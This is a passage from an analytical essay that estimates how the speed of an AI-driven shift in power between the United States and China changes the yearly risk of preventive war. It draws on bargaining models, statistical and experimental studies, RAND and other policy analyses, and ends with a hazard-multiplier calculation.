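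- **Wealth is useful for its own sake.** Chadefaux's example is China, which might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours.
- **One state may be less patient than the other.** A rising state that cares little about the future won't make large sacrifices now, even if its growth would later repay them. If its declining rival cares a great deal about the future, the two may fail to agree.

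AI raises most of these difficulties. Developers who handed over a copy of an AI system would keep the knowledge that accounts for part of its value, and the same system can serve both an economy and an army. Computing hardware is a more promising subject for negotiation because it is physical and countable. Patell and Guest think a credible promise of restraint might be feasible even if rivals were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, but only with significant policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

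Because leaders may differ in patience, the risk of war may also depend on which country AI favours. Chadefaux suggests that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pairing. An AI-driven gain for the United States over China would fit that description better than a gain for China. But discount rates are hard to observe, as Chadefaux notes, so this is a weak reason to use different multipliers for the two cases.

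States can also change the speed of a shift without a treaty. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) cites a model by Schram in which a declining state avoids a major war by starting low-level conflicts that slow its rival's rise. In Liu and Wen's own model, which they apply to US–China trade, the rising state keeps trade barriers in place. These barriers leave the declining state with less to gain from starting a trade war. Both methods are wasteful, but less so than the conflict they prevent. An estimate of a shift's speed that ignores such responses will overstate the danger, although the low-level conflicts in Schram's model may still appear in a dataset that counts every use of force.

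### If rivals can see the build-up

According to Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that power shifts large and fast enough to risk war almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities, and rarely from uneven economic growth. Japan and West Germany gained economically on the United States in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated their growth as a security threat.

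A military programme takes time to produce results. If a stronger rival can see the programme, it can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready. This threat deters the rising state from starting, so the dangerous shift never occurs. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the commitment problem does not cause war when power comes from fully observable investments with a delayed return. A preventive war requires uncertainty about whether the rising state is building anything. A state that wants to change the balance will hide its investment, and its rival may then attack on a false suspicion.

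Their main example is the Iraq War of 2003, which they explain by American uncertainty about whether Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, which he did not. A comment below Kocher's article quotes an objection by another political scientist, David Lake, who saw little sign of uncertainty because, in his view, everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "uncertainty". The model assumes only that officials cannot see the truth for themselves, which can be the case even when they are certain and wrong.

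The threat to attack deters a build-up only if it is credible, which is doubtful between nuclear powers. If the declining state would lose too much by attacking, the rising state can build openly. Those same expected losses also keep the declining state from attacking, so the build-up changes the balance of power without causing a preventive war.

Kocher used the argument to play down the risk of an American preventive war against China. China acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, and a state can cross that threshold only once. He saw one remaining danger, a Chinese navy able to project power worldwide, but China would need decades to build such a fleet and the United States would easily observe it.

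On this account, speed is dangerous mainly when it comes with secrecy. A rival that learns of a programme only shortly before it succeeds has little time to check its suspicions or make a threat that could still stop the programme. A forecaster who accepts the argument should apply a smaller multiplier to a fast shift that rivals can observe than to an equally fast one they can't. AI-driven shifts could be of either kind, since a large data centre is hard to hide but an improvement in the software it runs is not.

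## What the evidence shows about speed and war

Bargaining theory alone doesn't determine how much the yearly risk of war changes when power shifts faster, because the answer depends on costs and discount rates that nobody observes. Political scientists have looked for the effect in laboratory games, surveys, and two centuries of conflict data. Most results link larger or faster shifts to more conflict, but the estimated effects are often small, and few studies separate the speed of a shift from its size.

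### Slow transitions and fast ones

Two pieces of student research reach opposite conclusions. Carole Alsharabati's dissertation, *Dynamics of War Initiation* (1997), concluded that slower transitions are more likely to end in war. According to Fogg's summary, she argues that when one state overtakes another slowly, the two stay close in power for longer, which leaves more time for something to set off a conflict.

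Fogg expected the opposite. A declining state that is quickly losing its advantage has less time to think or negotiate, and it may rush to mobilise or buy arms. Its rival then does the same. Fogg accepted that both effects could exist, tried to find out which was stronger, and concluded that faster shifts bring more war.

Both could be right, because a slow transition leaves more years in which war could start, while a fast one may make each year more dangerous. In the earlier example of a transition compressed from 40 years to ten, the total chance of war stays the same only if the yearly hazard nearly quadruples. If speed raises the hazard by less than that, the fast transition is riskier in any given year but less likely overall to end in war. Fogg's data consist of dyad-years, so his results describe yearly risk.

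### Fogg's measure and results

Fogg's index measures each state's share of the world's total military and industrial capability. For each pair of states, he took the gap between their shares, subtracted the gap five years earlier and divided by five. He then ignored the direction of the change, because a gap that closes and reopens as one state overtakes another would otherwise look like two opposite events.

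Fogg sorted the dyad-years by the speed of this shift into 100 equal groups of about 5,700. War was very rare in the groups with slow shifts and rose steeply in the fastest fifth. He inferred that only very fast shifts matter, which would fit the threshold in Powell's model. But the way he sorted the data may explain the steep rise. On a scale where the fastest shift in the dataset scores 1, the average shift scores 0.009, so nearly all the variation in speed lies in the top groups. Even if risk rose in a straight line with speed, a chart of these groups would be flat for most of its length and steep at the end. When Fogg later fitted a curve with other factors held constant, he found little bend in it.

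His regressions estimate how much the yearly probability of war changes between the lowest and highest values of each measure.

| Measure of the shift | What else the regression includes | Change in probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Nothing | +12.2 points |
| Absolute | Relevance and the gap in power | +8.9 points |
| Absolute | Relevance, power, alliances, regime type and diplomatic ties, comparing each pair with itself over time | +6.4 points |
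| Absolute | Similar controls, plus interactions with relevance and the gap in power | −10.1 points when relevance and the gap are both zero |
| Proportional, with direction | Nothing | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Proportional, with direction | The same comparison of each pair with itself over time | −0.4 points, weakly significant |

The coefficient on speed turns negative in the fourth row, but that coefficient applies to two equally powerful states with no relevance to each other, meaning almost no ability to put pressure on each other. In the same regression, speed has a large positive interaction with relevance. Among equally powerful states, the coefficients imply that faster shifts go with more war once a pair's relevance is about average. The relevance of the United States and China to each other is far above average, so the negative coefficient is not a reason to expect a fast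 shift between them to be safer. The regression does show that the effect of speed varies greatly between pairs.

The 6.4-point estimate is the most useful of the simpler results because it compares each pair with itself, which removes permanent differences such as geography. It covers the full range from no shift to the fastest in the dataset, and very few pairs come near the top. A more ordinary fast shift, one standard deviation above average, is about four and a half times as fast as the average shift. The regression associates that increase with 0.2 percentage points more risk a year.

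Whether an increase of 0.2 percentage points is large depends on the starting risk. Fogg's regressions imply an average yearly risk of about 0.3 percent, so adding 0.2 points multiplies it by about 1.7. But the yearly rate among pairs that met his broader definition of a power transition was 3.2 percent, so the same increase multiplies it by only 1.06. The regression assumes that speed adds the same number of points to every pair's risk, so it can't show which multiplier is right for a dangerous pair.

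The version with interactions allows the effect of speed to vary. For an equally powerful pair with the highest possible relevance, it implies that the same increase in speed adds at least 1.7 percentage points, which would raise a 3.2 percent risk by about half.

### Why the estimate is weak

The absolute measure partly captures how big the two states are. If a country with 0.1 percent of the world's capability doubles its share, the gap with a neighbour of unchanged strength moves by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a country goes from 20 to 21 percent, the gap can move by a full point. The second change counts as ten times as fast, although the first would probably frighten a neighbour more. Large states also fight more often. Fogg controls for a pair's average power, but that may not fully remove the problem.

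A proportional measure should help, and the proportional results in the table show no sign that fast shifts are dangerous. But they are a poor test because the measure counts closing and widening gaps in opposite directions. If wars are common both when gaps close quickly and when they widen quickly, the two effects can cancel out. Fogg defines a proportional measure that ignores direction, which would be a better test, but he doesn't include it in any of his regression tables.

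Causation may also run from war to the power shift. Fogg's index includes the number of soldiers and military spending, and his five-year window ends in the year for which he records war or peace. A country that mobilised in August 1914 would therefore appear to have undergone a rapid power shift before the war, even though the war caused the mobilisation. Fogg acknowledges that a state may arm because it expects an attack, but replies that the shift would still help predict war even if it did not cause it. That defence works for someone watching for signs of mobilisation, but not for a forecaster who expects new technology to shift power, because the historical pattern may depend on states having armed for war.

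The problem may be worse than Fogg suggests. He reports that wars began in 0.11 percent of dyad-years, but his regression results imply an average of about 0.3 percent, possibly because the regressions include years when a war was already under way. If so, fighting would have caused some of the measured shifts.

Fogg also used linear regression for a very rare event. One of his equations gives an impossible −0.5 percent chance of war for a pair with no relevance, no gap in power and no recent shift. He took a typical prediction error of less than six percentage points as a sign that his model forecasts well. But giving every pair the same 0.3 percent chance every year would produce a typical error of about 5.5 points, almost exactly the same as his.

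Fogg wrote the thesis for a combined bachelor's and master's degree, and it was not peer-reviewed by a journal. Its very low p-values offer little reassurance, because with more than half a million observations even tiny effects can be statistically significant. Fogg also had no usable measure of whether states were dissatisfied with the existing order, because the database recorded this only for pairs of states that had fought. In addition, his index leaves out nuclear weapons.

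### Measuring the power that states expect

Because preventive war depends on forecasts, a better test would use the power that leaders expected a rival to gain. Bell and Johnson attempt this in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), using a statistical model of future power as a substitute for leaders' expectations. They found that as a state's expected future probability of winning a war increases, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it.

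Bell and Johnson's test is the closest of the statistical tests to the theory, because it measures the probability of victory, which is what shifts in the bargaining models, and its outcome is a war started by the state whose probability of victory would be falling. Fogg's data are less informative about who attacks. States that coders judged to be dissatisfied with the existing order started about half of his power-transition wars (49 percent under the broader definition and 53 percent under the narrower one). But a dissatisfied state isn't necessarily the rising one, so these figures don't show how many of the wars were preventive.

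Bell and Johnson's finding is good evidence that expected decline makes war more likely, but it is weaker evidence about speed, because an expected gain of a given size could arrive quickly or slowly. A forecaster comparing a 10-year transition with a 40-year one needs to know how the length of the transition affects the risk of war when the total gain is the same.

*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online teaching text about the causes of war, reports a simpler test. It covers pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were near each other or included at least one major power. The measure of the shift, taken from a 2020 study by Shirkey, is the proportional change in the two states' relative power from one year to the next. If two states start out equal and one then becomes 10 percent stronger than the other, the measure is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. The average is about 0.08 and the median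 0.05, so most yearly shifts are small.

The outcome measured is the start of a militarised dispute, which includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Disputes were significantly more likely, in the statistical sense, to start in the year before a larger shift, but the chapter concludes that the effect is negligible in practice. The headline estimate compares no shift with a shift of 1, which would mean that one state had lost all its power relative to the other, and real shifts are far smaller.

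Because this measure is proportional and ignores direction, the result is some evidence that Fogg's finding did not arise only from the size of the states. However, the shift is measured after the dispute, so a dispute that leads to mobilisation or defeat could cause the shift that is supposed to explain it. The test also looks only one year ahead. Leaders who fear a rival's strength ten years from now may see no unusual change next year, which would make the estimated effect too small.

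### Why a fast riser may prefer to wait

All these tests measure the combined behaviour of two states, and a faster shift may make one more willing to fight and the other less. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow, 1992) models when each side becomes willing to fight. In the model, a rising state is more willing if it tolerates risk, dislikes the existing order and expects to lose little in a war. It is also more willing when a parameter that seems to represent its growth is lower. This makes intuitive sense, since a state that is growing quickly has more to gain by waiting until it is stronger. Kim and Morrow could not prove the growth result for every case, but it held across the typical values they tried.

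A faster shift could therefore make the declining state more willing to attack and the rising state more willing to wait. The net effect would depend on which of them was more likely to start a war. If China were gaining quickly on the United States, for example, a forecaster might raise the estimated risk of an American attack and lower that of a Chinese one. A single slope fitted to all wars combines these opposing effects.

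Kim and Morrow also doubt that the moment when two states become equal is special. A predictable rise should have the same effect on a state's demands whether it brings the state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's strength. If they are right, a count of overtakings, or a test limited to pairs close in power, will miss many of the shifts that matter. They also concluded from their statistical work that a measure of a state's strength has to include support from its allies. Fogg left this support out because he found no reliable way to measure it for so many pairs.

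They also argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so power transitions cause small wars, some of which grow when other powers join in. The First World War, for example, began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia. If they are right, even a reliable estimate of how the speed of a shift affects the outbreak of fighting would not show how it affects the risk of major war. A forecaster would still need to estimate how often fighting spreads or escalates, which a faster shift might affect differently.

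### Experiments with shifting power

In an experiment, the researcher decides which participants face a shift in power, so the conflict can't have caused the shift. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned laboratory subjects to conditions that create a commitment problem, to isolate its effect on their bargaining. Other researchers, including Quek (2016), have tested shifting power in abstract games, in which participants are just "player A" or "player B". According to Tingley, in *Rising Power on the Mind*, people in such games more often reject a proposed division when the proposer's bargaining power is about to grow, even though rejection leaves both players worse off. The effect disappears when the shift is small.

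The bargaining models predict that difference between large and small shifts. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011), an earlier experimental paper, focuses on patience. It tests a model in which players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. In this model, the commitment problem gets worse when players are more likely to meet again, just as it does when states are more patient.

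In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley moved from abstract games to a story about international politics. In late 2013 and early 2014, he recruited 1,372 Americans online and asked them to imagine an island divided between the United States and another country. The other country proposed taking a small part of the American territory. Some participants read that the other country would become slightly more powerful, and others read that it would become much more powerful. Participants then chose whether the United States should accept or reject the proposal.

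Those who read about a large shift were significantly more likely to reject it, but only if the two governments would not be making a public agreement. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which an unenforceable promise should make no difference. Tingley suggests that many people believe governments should keep their word, or expect others to think so.

A separate group of 1,388 people read a story in which the United States had already become stronger and could demand more land. They were more willing to demand it after a large gain in power than after a small one, but less aggressive overall than the people who faced decline. The story also said that many Americans were unhappy with the existing division of land. When Tingley removed that statement in another experiment, support for taking more land vanished. People in a declining state may therefore fear a rival's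 future demands more than people in the rising state want to make them.

Participants also explained their choices in their own words. Those facing decline most often said that the United States should use its strength while it still had it, and a large shift made people more likely to give this reason. Many participants wrote about the costs of conflict, and those who did rarely favoured rejection. So the commitment problem influences how some people reason, while others weigh the costs without thinking much about the future balance of power.

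These experiments are little help in estimating the size of the slope for states. In every version of Tingley's island story, roughly 30 to 70 percent of participants chose the aggressive option, so a large shift could not have raised that share much more than twofold. But rejecting a demand in a survey is much easier than starting a war, especially against a nuclear power. Tingley argues that ordinary adults can stand in for leaders because leaders vary psychologically just as other people do, and that leaders pay attention to public opinion anyway. This is a reasonable case that governments have the same fears, but it doesn't show that they act on them as often as the participants did.

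The experiment also varied how much stronger the other country would become, not how long this would take. An experiment on speed would describe the same final balance of power to every participant and vary only the number of years needed to reach it.

### The slope that the evidence allows

Faster shifts probably raise the yearly risk of war. Bell and Johnson's test supports the preventive motive most directly. In the experiments, people reason as the theory assumes, and Fogg's absolute measure also suggests a higher risk after accounting for relevance. Alsharabati's result is not strong evidence against this, because a slow transition can produce more wars in total simply by lasting longer. Kim and Morrow's model is a better reason for doubt, since a fast riser may be less willing to fight. The effect on yearly risk could be zero or even slightly negative.

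The size of the effect is much less certain. For a shift about four and a half times as fast as the average, Fogg's estimates imply multipliers from about 1.06 to 1.7, depending on the regression and the starting risk. The teaching text's result suggests a multiplier close to 1. For the fastest shift in Fogg's data, the 6.4-point estimate would raise a yearly risk of 3.2 percent to 9.6 percent, a multiplier of 3. His regression with interactions would give a much larger figure for a highly relevant pair, but that figure relies on very few cases. The historical evidence therefore reasonably supports a range from 1 to 3, with the lower half more plausible for shifts of ordinary speed. This range does not cover shifts faster than any in the data.

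If the 40-year transition is compressed into ten years, the total chance of war is 29 percent with a multiplier of 1 on the annual risk, 51 percent with a multiplier of 2 and 66 percent with a multiplier of 3. All three are below the 75 percent for the full 40 years, so the faster transition would be less likely to end in war even if each year were three times as dangerous.

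## How fast AI is expected to shift power between states

To choose a multiplier, a forecaster needs an expected speed. This can mean how quickly the forecaster thinks AI will change the odds of winning a war, or how quickly national leaders think it will. The bargaining models depend on what leaders expect.

### Forecasters' beliefs and leaders' beliefs

The prospect of a fast shift makes preventive war more likely only if the leaders of the state that would lose power believe in it while they can still act. A forecaster's own belief in a fast shift matters only indirectly, because real progress in AI is one of the things that could persuade those leaders.

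A forecaster and a state's leaders can differ in how likely they think a fast AI-driven shift is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the forecaster sees a 30 percent chance of such a shift. If one is coming, the leaders of the state that would lose power have a 40 percent chance of recognising it in time. If none is coming, they have a 5 percent chance of wrongly believing in one. The chance that they expect a fast shift is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 16 percent. That is roughly half the forecaster's figure, and more than a fifth of it comes from false alarms.

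The argument for racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) also depends on what leaders believe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the argument assumes states know superintelligence might bring a decisive military advantage, since they would otherwise have no motive to race. The same knowledge would give a rival reason to fear losing. Signs that a government is racing are therefore also signs that it could come to see a rival's progress as a threat.

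### What leaders in Washington and Beijing seem to believe

American leaders often talk as if AI will decide the contest with China. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power within a few years would have strong reasons not to let its rival buy the hardware.

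Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. But public behaviour is an imperfect guide to private beliefs, and China could start racing if its leaders came to accept the American account.

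*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives reasons to expect Chinese leaders to have roughly accurate beliefs about American AI progress. China has capable spies, and American AI projects probably lack the security to keep their technical progress hidden. But IAPS also says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will scale to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, Chinese leaders could be late to recognise a fast shift in power.

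Patell and Guest describe research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing program. The military researchers consistently treated the abilities of DeepMind, a British-based company owned by Google, as an extension of American state power. Private companies do most advanced AI development in the United States, so Chinese leaders might see a threat in a commercial product that the American government doesn't control.

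In November 2024, the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025). AI was also on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). These talks are weak evidence about how fast either government expects power to shift, because leaders who worry about accidents would hold them even if they expected no shift. Overall, neither government is clearly behaving as if it expects a decisive shift within a few years.

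### From better AI to better odds in a war

AI can shift power between the United States and China only if one country's developers are ahead of the other's. That country's economy or armed forces must then use the better AI, and that use must change who would probably win a war.

The usual measures of AI progress don't capture these steps. Researchers track test scores and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every six months, it will grow 16-fold in two years. But if Chinese and American systems both improve at this rate, the odds of winning a war may not change at all, because task length doesn't measure one state's strength relative to another's. Tests of AI ability are also unreliable. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments as imprecise and frequently wrong, and note that AI is harder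 to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about which of them the same progress favours.

**The gap between developers.** There are good reasons to expect an American lead, but they don't establish its length. Patell and Guest write that the United States has several advantages in AI development, and that a small early lead could compound. IAPS mentions China's smaller supply of computing power. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of government policy. Comparing each country's best model would miss any advantage China gains that way. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

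Even an accurate estimate of the gap in months would be hard to interpret. Suppose China stays eight months behind and some useful measure of AI ability grows exponentially. If ability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.6 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every four months, they are four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 256 times. An intelligence explosion could therefore turn a modest lead into a huge one even if the follower fell no further behind in time.

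AI companies can adopt their own systems quickly, and Rendall and colleagues say coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. Armed forces usually take longer because they have to buy equipment, train people and change how they fight. Patell and Guest report that in 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The awards are evidence that the American military wants the technology, but they are little help in predicting when the technology will make it fight better.

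Some experts expect AI to speed up technology in general. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological development would become over ten times faster within the five years after AI outperformed people on most tasks. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it likely that a century of technological progress will happen in a decade if AI companies keep scaling up without an agreement to slow down.

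These are opinions about invention, and AI experts have no special knowledge of how quickly armies adopt inventions. The survey is also old for such a fast-moving field, and estimates of the time until AGI have since become much shorter. A country could build the best AI and still be slow to benefit from it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to an athletic contest with several events and emphasises resilience and risk management over speed alone.

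AI's effect on the odds of winning a war is the least certain part, since states armed with AGI have never fought each other. In a preliminary assessment, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) recommend that the American military use AI to support deception, decentralised command, resistance to cyberattack and large numbers of weapons. Deception and resilience can help a force survive against a better-equipped enemy, so AI may not simply favour whichever side has the best model.

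Even the direction of the change is uncertain. *Superpowers and AGI*, from CNAS, an American security think tank, describes how AGI might increase or reduce the power of either the United States or China. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection edited by Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues, considers whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive capabilities to more actors. If AGI mainly spread destructive capabilities, the world could become much more dangerous without any large shift in power between the United States and China.

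### The dispute over a decisive advantage

Much of the concern about speed assumes that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest define this as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. That goes well beyond better odds in a conventional war. The state would also have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level.

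Analysts who take the possibility seriously describe several ways it might happen. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help to build a missile defence that nothing could penetrate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain that the case for racing needs some such mechanism, because it assumes that economic and technological superiority becomes military superiority. If it doesn't, losing the race is much less frightening. (Both also worked on the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent assessments.)

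The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang expect states to fear a rival's dominance enough to act. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. They also suggest, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

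*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. The lack of a threshold is a problem for any model in which leaders see one large shift approaching, because if progress looks gradual, they may never find a moment when attacking seems clearly better than waiting another month.

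Other sceptics doubt that a state would gain a decisive advantage by being the only one with powerful AI. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming work, considers this unlikely because a demanding set of technical conditions would all have to hold. As a rough illustration, if a disarming attack required five independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, it would succeed only about 17 percent of the time. Fearon similarly expects countermeasures to defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, even if the attacker has help from superintelligence.

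*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on this question. Its nuclear example involves a state considering a first strike. The strike succeeds with probability π and brings a gain V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D from retaliation, and it pays a cost I either way. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than:

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

If I is negligible and the strike has an even chance of success, the gain has to exceed D, the damage from retaliation. If the strike is 90 percent likely to succeed, the gain only has to exceed a ninth of D. At 100 percent, D drops out of the formula, so retaliation no longer deters a strike.

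The paper's model of an AGI race assumes that the first state to control AGI dominates the other completely. Under this assumption, waiting doesn't protect a state, and the size of a possible global catastrophe doesn't affect when a state is willing to deploy AGI. Coates and Fearon doubt that dominance would be total. The model can't settle that dispute, but it shows how leaders might reason if they accepted the assumption.

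A decisive advantage would also weaken some of the reassurance in Powell's model. In that model, two evenly matched and very patient states never fight if war would destroy more than a third of the value in dispute. But this assumes that war is as destructive after the power shift as before it. Suppose a war today would destroy half the value, while the rising state could later fight without destroying any of it and win with 90 percent probability. The declining state can expect 25 percent of the value by fighting now, and the rising state can expect 90 percent by waiting. These shares add up to 115 percent, so no settlement can satisfy both. If a war today would destroy 90 percent of the value, the shares add up to only 95 percent and a settlement is still possible. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage preventive war less if leaders expect their deterrent to fail later, although the prospect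 of a sufficiently destructive war would still deter them.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have full reason to fear a decisive advantage only if it believed that such an advantage was possible, that the United States was on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a leader gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three being true would be only 12.5 percent. The rival might also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case American promises of restraint would only have to last until the rival caught up.

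Rendall and colleagues are less willing than Coates and Fearon to dismiss the possibility of a decisive advantage. They compare people trying to work out whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But difficulty in imagining a method only justifies uncertainty about whether one exists. Their argument about crises is stronger. Even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to use force. They add that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

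### RAND's work on preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash studied this motive in their working paper and judged preventive war over AGI unlikely. They reached the same judgment in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which analyses three scenarios. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes that version's four main variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025).

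- **The expected shift in power.** This corresponds to the size and duration of the shift in the bargaining models.
- **How well different preventive strategies would work.** An attack that delays a rival's AI programme by six months is much less attractive than one that ends it.
- **What those strategies would cost.** A cyberattack might cost far less than an air campaign, but any attack on a nuclear power could escalate.
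- **How inevitable conflict seems.** Leaders are more likely to attack if they expect a stronger rival to fight them or make excessive demands.

The simple bargaining models leave out the second variable, because they assume that the winner of a war no longer has to worry about its rival. But an attack on data centres might leave researchers, designs and copies of AI systems untouched. RAND's researchers also suggest making attacks harder by spreading AI development across several well-protected data centres. The fourth variable is worrying in the US–China case because, according to RAND's paper on cooperation, each side has an extremely negative view of the other's intentions.

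According to passages Clark quotes, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. A fast shift is therefore less threatening if a rival expects it to reverse. Clark notes that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders may feel they have time to catch up. He also sees a dilemma for government advisers, because convincing leaders that AGI will be very powerful could make them more willing to attack.

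A summary of RAND's research, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, says uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is. These conclusions come from reasoning about scenarios, which can identify dangerous beliefs but can't show how common they are.

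RAND has also developed a game, Breakwater, to explore the same questions. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that the game examines when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how beliefs about the timeline of AI development affect their willingness to take risks. RAND presents its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Even after many more plays, the game would be more useful for studying how people reason under pressure than for estimating how often real leaders would attack, since players don't face the consequences of a nuclear war.

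### Three assumed durations

None of this evidence supports a single best estimate of speed, but a forecaster can work with several assumed durations for the same power shift. Suppose two states are evenly matched and AI raises one side's chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 percent, so that Δ is 0.4. If the shift takes 20, 10 or 2 years, its average speed is 2, 4 or 20 percentage points a year. These durations are illustrative, not forecasts. Each begins when the chance of winning starts to change, which may be years after AI starts to improve quickly.

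The length of the leader's head start limits how large the shift can be. Suppose full military use of AI is worth 40 points against a rival that has none, and that the benefit builds up evenly. If the buildup takes 20 years and the rival follows the same path one year behind, the leader's advantage never exceeds 2 points. With the same head start, the advantage peaks at 4 points if the buildup takes ten years and at 20 points if it takes two. To gain the full 40 points, the leader has to finish before its rival begins, or something has to hold the rival back.

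A **20-year shift** would be consistent with AI spreading through armed forces at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. Over that time, a rival could copy, spy and adapt, so a lead of a year or two in AI models wouldn't be enough to shift the balance of power. The leader would need a lasting advantage in something hard to match, such as computing power or the capacity to turn designs into weapons.

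For the shift to take ten years, AI would have to speed up military research, and governments would have to buy and deploy the results much faster than usual. The rival would also have to stay well behind for most of the decade, despite its own espionage and investment. Leaders on both sides would probably see new forces appearing and have time to revise their expectations.

A **two-year shift** would probably require something like an intelligence explosion, and military uses that didn't depend on building new factories and fleets. Cyber operations are one candidate, because a state can deploy software quickly. Between nuclear powers, a shift this large would also be hard unless AI undermined the weaker side's ability to retaliate, the step Coates and Fearon find least plausible. The leader would need a head start of only about two years, but its rival would have very little time to recognise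 the danger. If the rival's leaders dismissed the threat until the shift was nearly complete, it would be too late for them to start a preventive war, however fast their power had declined.

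## Turning speed into a rate multiplier

A forecaster can turn the expected speed of a power shift into a multiplier in two ways. The first scales the historical hazard directly, using an assumed rule for how risk grows with speed. The second starts from the bargaining condition for war, treats the cost of fighting as uncertain, and calculates how often a shift of a given length would meet that condition. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for the United States and China.

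### Scaling the hazard

If a power shift of the usual size happens s times faster than usual, the forecaster multiplies the yearly hazard of war by s^β, where β determines how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If β is 0, speed has no effect. Doubling the speed raises the hazard by about 41 percent if β is 0.5 and doubles it if β is 1.

A faster shift also finishes sooner, so the forecaster divides its duration by s. Total exposure to risk is the yearly hazard times the number of years, so speeding up the shift multiplies total exposure by s^β / s, or s^(β − 1).

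The earlier examples compounded risk year by year, which becomes inaccurate when the hazard is high. Letting the risk build up continuously is simpler here, and makes the chance of war 1 − e^(−exposure). A hazard of 2 percent a year over 30 years gives an exposure of 0.6 and a 45 percent chance of war. If the shift runs five times faster, it takes six years, and the chance of war depends on β.

| β | Yearly hazard | Exposure over six years | Chance of war |
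|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.27 | 24% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.60 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1.34 | 74% |

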